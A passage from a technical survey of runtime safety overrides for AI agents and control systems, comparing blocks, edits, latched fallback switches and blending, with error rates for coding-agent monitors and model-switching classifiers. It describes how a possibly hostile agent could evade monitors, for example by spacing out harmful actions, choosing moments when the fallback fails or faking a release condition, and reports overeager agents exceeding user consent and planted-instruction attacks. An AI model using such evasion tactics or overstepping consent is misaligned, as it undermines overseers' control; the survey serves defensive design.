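Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives rather than from the block. They also wrote and tested the rules on the same tasks. They could easily have tried a minimal edit for baggage by having the code correct the number of free bags in the request. It is hard to think of a smaller version of a forbidden cancellation that the airline would want.

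### What stricter checks cost

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, compared looser and stricter checks on the same company workload. The looser monitor checked the user's role and a list of permitted tools. The stricter one also considered the sensitivity of the data, the remaining budget, whether a person had approved the action, and whether one agent was passing work to another with fewer restrictions. The workload contained 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones:

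| Measure | Looser checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of checks | 91 ms | 184 ms |

Of the stricter monitor's 798 interventions on unsafe actions, 619 were plain blocks and 121 were requests for human approval. In the other 58, the agent had used up much of its budget without saving any work, and the monitor steered it towards producing a draft or checkpoint. This resembles masking more than editing, because the monitor limits what the agent may do next but the agent still writes the action. Most interventions are blocks under either monitor, so the comparison tests when to intervene and provides little evidence about how to intervene.

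On this workload, where 43% of the actions were unsafe, the stricter checks caught 233 more unsafe actions and raised only 23 more false alarms. The trade-off is less favorable when dangerous actions are rare. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, the stricter checks would catch about three more dangerous actions at the same rates and raise about 210 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the three actions are and how a false alarm affects the agent's work.

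The extra 33 milliseconds hardly matter for an agent that takes seconds to write each request, but they would use up a third of the time available to the car that needs a decision every tenth of a second.

Most of the unsafe actions that still got through involved wrong or missing labels, such as a misclassified document or a command with no risk tag. More rules would not have fixed these cases, because the rules depended on correct labels. The stricter monitor did worst on attempts to escape a restricted computing environment, stopping 34 of 43.

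### Coding agents that get another try

Claude Code and Codex, the two widely used coding agents whose developers have published error rates, both rely on blocking actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way. OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. If the reviewer denies an action, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

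Claude Code also scans web pages and files for planted instructions and, when it finds something suspicious, adds a warning to what the agent reads. Neither product rewrites a dangerous command into the nearest safe one.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely Codex's reviewer intervenes. Out of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the restricted area and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

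The two companies' tests give these error rates:

| Error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of actions sent for review |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Data theft or planted instructions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 0.7% of synthetic attacks |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user agreed to. The columns can't be used to rank the products, because the companies used different test cases and counted different actions. Some of the denials counted in Codex's 0.9% may have been correct. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, Codex's miss rate for planted instructions rose to 9.8%, though they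 considered many of the missed cases too minor to deny.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent, so switching to a trusted fallback or editing the action would have failed too. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

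The false-alarm rate explains why both companies let the agent try again. At 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. A latched fallback would therefore take over because of a false alarm in more than half of such sessions. With a block, Anthropic says, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. However, blocking also gives an agent with a bad plan more attempts. Claude Code limits the number of blocks, after which it brings in a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. Codex also stops after repeated denials.

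The person may not be a safer fallback than the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one routine approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person asked only after several blocks may be more alert than a tester clicking through routine requests, but the study didn't test that.

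In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs tested how much blocking adds to an agent's own caution. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and in 5.83% with Codex's reviewer switched on. The reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. The Claude models fell for an average of only 0.09% of attacks without a monitor and none with one, so the monitor could prevent very few. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon after the tests, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

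Outside coding, Ramnauth and colleagues used a second model to check an AI system's replies during small talk, autism therapy at home and efforts to calm pupils in schools. Their system can hold back a reply, have the first model write another (again a block followed by a retry), or redirect the conversation.

### Services that switch to a weaker model

AI companies use switches when the danger is what a powerful model knows. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers that check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for subjects such as building cyberattacks and certain kinds of biology. When a classifier flags a request, the service discards the request to Fable and runs it on a less capable Opus model. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, so this is a latched switch that the user can release. If the user has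 turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, which is a block.

The main purpose is to stop people misusing the model, whereas most of the monitors described so far guard against the agent's own mistakes. The fallback can therefore be trusted for its limited abilities rather than its intentions, even though nobody has proved that Opus behaves safely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 is a suitable fallback because it has less knowledge of biology and so cannot help a malicious user as much. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request a second time.

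The switch has some of the same weaknesses as those in engineered control systems. If a user returns to Fable while the flagged message is still in the conversation, a classifier may trigger the fallback again, much as an unlatched monitor switches back and forth repeatedly near the edge of the safe set. The classifiers also scan web pages, files and connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger the fallback.

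When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified switches, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Many were certainly false alarms, because the company had set the classifiers to catch requests it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than for any earlier model. A classifier added in June blocked one newly reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

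In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. The system became much less intrusive for users even though it still responded to alarms in the same way, so a developer who finds switches too disruptive should check the monitor before replacing the design.

Anthropic chooses its response according to the danger. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that, for Opus 5 and 5.5, the service blocks attempts to extract the models' hidden reasoning but sends requests for help with cyberattacks to a less capable model.

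When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs extra safety checks, OpenAI tells some users that they can retry with a faster model that may be less capable. OpenAI may also temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews an account's activity, and it warns that this can affect legitimate security work.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to Codex, describes an automatic fallback in which the service sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests there until the user obtained approval for security work or the restriction expired. False alarms do much more harm when the restriction covers a whole account, because a developer whose ordinary security testing kept triggering the classifier could lose the stronger model for unrelated work too.

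## Choosing a design or combining both

A developer should first check whether the system needs an override. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the job, if engineers can verify the agent directly, or if a failure would do little harm. An override costs money and adds parts that can break or give an attacker a way in. A company that only needs to read billing data could use a simple script instead of an agent.

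### Five questions in order

If an override is worthwhile, these questions narrow the choice of design. Questions 1 to 3 can rule designs out, and questions 4 and 5 help choose between those that remain.

1. Can a rule describe the whole harm? If so, an edit or a block may be enough. If the rule catches only part of it, prefer a switch, which also takes away the agent's control over whatever the rule leaves out.
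2. Is there a meaningful distance between actions? If not, rule out edits, apart from replacements that somebody has approved in advance.
3. Is there a fallback that is safe from every state in which it might take over? If not, rule out the switch. Use an edit if question 2 allows it, or a block if the system can safely stay as it is.
4. Could the agent be working against the monitor? If it only makes mistakes, an edit is reasonable. If it might be an adversary, prefer a latched switch.
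5. How much harm does a false alarm do? The more it does, the stronger the case for an edit, or for a switch that lasts only one action.

If the answers rule out all three responses, the developer has to reduce what the agent can do, for example by removing its permission to delete data.

The first question is easy to answer too quickly. A geofence, for example, stops a drone from doing harm outside its area but does not protect the people inside. A useful check is to list the worst things an agent could do while obeying the rule, since an edit leaves the agent free to do all of them.

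The answer to the third question depends on when the fallback takes over. Haroon and colleagues used a fallback that pushes harder the further the system tilts. Beyond a certain angle it would need more force than the motors can produce, so they set the monitor to switch to the fallback before that point. For example, if the motors can supply 10 newtons and the fallback uses 1 newton per degree of tilt, the motors reach their limit at 10 degrees, and the monitor might switch at 8.

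Several fallbacks may together cover every state when no single one does. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that can also switch between verified fallbacks (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and even the worst case was less than a tenth of the time available. Rapid switching between two fallbacks can make the system unstable even if each is stable on its own, so designers have to prove that it won't, or keep each fallback in control for a minimum time. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several fallbacks in parallel and uses them to edit the agent's action. It picks the fallback that leaves the agent the widest choice of actions from among those whose paths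 stay safe.

False alarms do far more harm in some systems than in others. Hobbs and colleagues compare the F-16 with a lift. If a lift door wrongly detects a person, the passengers can take the stairs, so engineers can accept many false alarms to avoid injuring somebody. In the F-16, a false alarm triggers a pull-up that interrupts the mission, so engineers can accept very few.

A better fallback also makes false alarms less harmful. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that performs less well but provably reaches the goal. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined system is also guaranteed to reach the goal, so a mistaken switch to the fallback reduces performance but doesn't make the task fail.

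If both designs are still possible, smoothness may matter. Hobbs and colleagues say that edits eliminate chattering, but Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of edits, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn a constraint on and off. They probably disagree because chattering depends on noise and the time between checks, so a developer should measure it on the real system.

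Here are the five questions applied to three systems:

| Question | Drone in a geofence | Agent paying bills | Possibly hostile agent running servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule cover the whole harm? | yes, if nobody is inside the fence | partly: a cap limits the loss | no |
| Is distance meaningful? | yes | only where part-payment is useful | no |
| Is there a safe fallback? | hovering | asking the user, unless a deadline is close | a tested read-only script, if no change is half finished |
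| Could the agent be an adversary? | no | planted text could mislead it | yes |
| What does a false alarm cost? | a short detour | a late payment | hours of lost work |
| Choice | edit, with hovering as a backup | ask the user, and edit only listed payments | latched switch |

In the last column, questions 4 and 5 conflict. The possible hostility favours a latch, while the lost work counts against it.

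### Comparing expected costs

A rough calculation can help settle such conflicts. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is malicious, and suppose that:

- harm costs 1,000;
- an edit costs 0.5 and leaves a 5% chance of harm if the action was malicious, and none otherwise;
- a switch costs 3, and the fallback fails with probability 0.001, causing the same harm.

The numbers are only illustrative. The expected cost of each response to a flagged action is:

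edit: 0.5 + 0.05 × 1,000 × p = 0.5 + 50p

switch: 3 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 4

The two are equal when p is 7%, and above that the switch is cheaper. Changing one assumption at a time can move this threshold a long way:

| Changed assumption | Switch is cheaper when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A malicious agent gets three tries against the edit | about 2.4% |
| The edit leaves a 1% chance of harm | 35% |
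| The fallback costs 20 because it stays in control longer | 41% |
| A malicious agent can pick moments when the fallback fails 5% of the time | never |

In the last row, the switch's cost is 4 + 49p, which is higher than the edit's at every p up to 100%. A low average failure rate is therefore not enough against an adversary that can choose when the fallback takes over.

The value of p depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so improving the monitor can change which response is best. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions and about 100 false alarms a day, p is about 9% if every dangerous action is malicious, which is barely enough to justify a switch. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, p rises to about 50%. The loss per alarm is then 25.5 for an edit and still 4 for a switch.

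### Editing first, then switching

A monitor can edit at first and switch to a latched fallback if edits become frequent or large, because repeated alarms are evidence that the agent is malicious. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is malicious, and that a malicious agent is five times as likely as an honest one to cause any given alarm. The chance rises to about 5% after one alarm and about 20% after two. If a malicious agent's flagged actions are all malicious, the 7% threshold applies, so the monitor should edit after the first alarm and switch after the second. This calculation assumes that alarms are independent. An honest agent starting an unfamiliar job may cause several in a row for the same reason, and those are weaker evidence of malice.

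Counting edits works badly for controllers that run quickly. In the car example with k = 1 and ten checks a second, an agent that commands full throttle receives three edits in less than a third of a second. A limit on the total size of the corrections would work better for the car.

With the combination, an agent can also avoid triggering the fallback by spacing out its harmful actions. Suppose the fallback takes over at the third edit within 100 actions. An agent that proposes something harmful every 50 actions never triggers it, and gets 200 attempts in 10,000 actions. If each has a 5% chance of success, about ten will succeed. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on edits for the whole session.

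However few edits it has made, the monitor must also switch while the fallback can still recover, which takes care of infeasible edits too.

### Four plans for a spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues propose a sequence of increasingly drastic responses for spacecraft:

- *Plan A* is the primary controller, which may be unverified.
- *Plan B* is an unlatched filter, which can be a switch or an edit.
- *Plan C* is a latched backup, such as moving to a parking orbit. It takes over if Plan B is not enough, if a fault undermines Plan B, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate.
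- *Plan D* acts immediately to prevent the loss of the spacecraft. An example is "sun safe mode", which points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

A similar sequence for an agent that runs servers could begin with the agent and a monitor that blocks individual commands. Plan C could be a read-only script that stays in control until an engineer releases it, and Plan D could revoke the agent's credentials.

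Each plan has to work from the states in which the previous one fails. For example, revoking credentials halfway through a server migration could leave the service down. Plans that share a sensor can also fail together. A monitor that tries each plan in turn may run out of time, so it should be able to go straight to Plan D.

### Monitors at several levels of control

Hobbs and colleagues also describe *nested* runtime assurance, in which every level of control has its own monitor and fallback. On an unmanned aircraft:

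- the lowest monitor keeps the aircraft stable;
- the next checks the commands that steer it between waypoints;
- another checks that the waypoints themselves are safe;
- the highest checks how the aircraft's tasks serve the mission.

The levels can use different designs. An edit suits the steering commands, which are numbers, while a switch suits the mission plan, where a small change may have a large effect on the mission. The higher monitors can also catch faults that a collision monitor would miss, such as the skipped checkpoints in Tsai and Hariri's simulator.

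The levels can work against each other. Suppose the lowest monitor weakens a turn to keep the aircraft stable. The guidance software detects that the aircraft is off course and orders a sharper turn, which the monitor weakens again. To avoid this, each monitor should report its overrides to the level above.

Some designs add monitors for other problems. A failure monitor runs integrity checks on the sensors. An *interlock* monitor stops a recovery that is normally safe but dangerous in the circumstances, such as a sudden movement by a robot attached to another robot. Either monitor can raise a false alarm, which disables a recovery that the system may need.

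### Blending the two commands

Instead of choosing between the agent's command and the fallback's, a monitor can take a weighted average:

u = (1 − λ)·u_agent + λ·u_fallback

The weight λ is the fallback's share of the blend. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* sets λ = e^(−βh) within the safe set, where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h is large and λ is close to 0. λ rises to 1 at the edge, where h is 0, so the fallback has full control there. Since the fallback alone can keep the system in the safe set, the blend can too.

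In September 2024 the researchers tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a level 180-degree turn as the fallback. Over five flights they completed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between them. The software limited g-forces by simply capping the command, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The model represented the aircraft as a single point and left out wind, so the flights are some evidence that blending can work with a simplified model.

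Blending causes problems when the agent and the fallback give opposite commands. In the car example, the agent commands u = 1 and the fallback u = −1, so the blend is u = 1 − 2λ. With β = 1, the two commands cancel when h is 0.69, and the car coasts towards the wall. It brakes as h falls further, so it stays safe. But when *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* simulated a blend on the same problem, the car's motion oscillated at the wall. The paper's solution is to calculate the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier constraints. For the car, this gives the same result as an edit filter built from a fallback's path, with much less computation.

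Jäger and colleagues add that a blend can create new points where the system gets stuck. They also warn that proving a blend safe may require bringing in the fallback earlier than necessary. Blending makes no sense for most software, because there is no command halfway between deleting a database and keeping it.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* blends the agent's actions with the fallback's while the agent is still learning. Training also adjusts how sharply the fallback's share, λ, rises near the edge of the safe region. When half of the safety margin is gone, that share is 27% with a sharpness of 2 and under 1% with a sharpness of 10. At the edge, the fallback always has full control.

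In four simulated tasks, the blended agents committed no safety violations. On the quadrotor task, agents with a Simplex switch averaged 50 violations and agents with a barrier-function edit averaged 877. A correctly built switch or edit should allow none, so these violations are partly due to errors in the models or settings that the switch and edit relied on. Blending also brings in the fallback earlier, which alone adds a safety margin.

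Letting training set the sharpness is risky if the agent might be an adversary. In the experiments, training raised the sharpness when the fallback interfered with the task, so the agent's reward helps determine how late the fallback steps in. A developer who distrusts the agent should fix the sharpness in advance.

### Acceptance tests

Before deployment, the developer should run the same tasks from the same starting states with the override on, with it off, and with the fallback in control throughout. Comparing the first two shows how much harm the override prevents and how much it interferes. The third helps estimate the loss from switching to the fallback, which is an input to the expected-cost calculation. The developer should then replace the agent with one that deliberately tries to break the rules, as the VISTA pilots did.

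The next test is to force handovers from difficult states, even if the agent is behaving well. For the car, one such state is 8 units from the wall at speed 4, where only full braking will stop the car in time. For software, testers can trigger the fallback halfway through a multi-step change. With a combined design, they should also trigger it right after an edit and right after the agent regains control.

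To be 95% confident that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 independent, representative handovers without a failure. By the same calculation, the F-16's 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.18%, while 14 successful tests support only a rate below about 19%. Random tests are also weak evidence of how the fallback would perform against an agent that looks for the worst moment, so an adversarial test agent should choose some of the starting states. A proof that covers every starting state reduces the number of tests needed, but testers still have to check that the real system matches the model used in the proof.

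Testers should also freeze, delay, shift and remove sensor readings, first one at a time and then in pairs. For a monitor that reads text, they can remove labels, mark confidential documents as public and insert false claims of approval. They should write down the correct response before each test, because the monitor should act after some faults but not others. One F-16 requirement, which is easy to forget to test, is that the system becomes available again once a fault has cleared. Jäger and colleagues tested first in a simulation that matched their model, then in a simulator that included effects the model left out, and finally on the physical robot.

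The last test covers how the fallback returns control to the agent. While the fallback is in charge, the test agent should keep requesting the action that triggered it, to show whether control returns too early or switches back and forth. Testers should also check that the agent can't meet the release condition by itself, for example by writing "resolved" in a file that the monitor reads. Two more checks come again from the F-16 requirements, which have the system announce when a recovery starts and ends and record data about each one. A software agent also needs to know what the fallback changed, or it may repeat or undo that work.

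Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the agent. But a new agent may trigger the override more often, and it may find mistakes in a learned monitor that the old agent never found. The developer should therefore repeat the on-and-off comparison and the adversarial tests for each new version of the agent.
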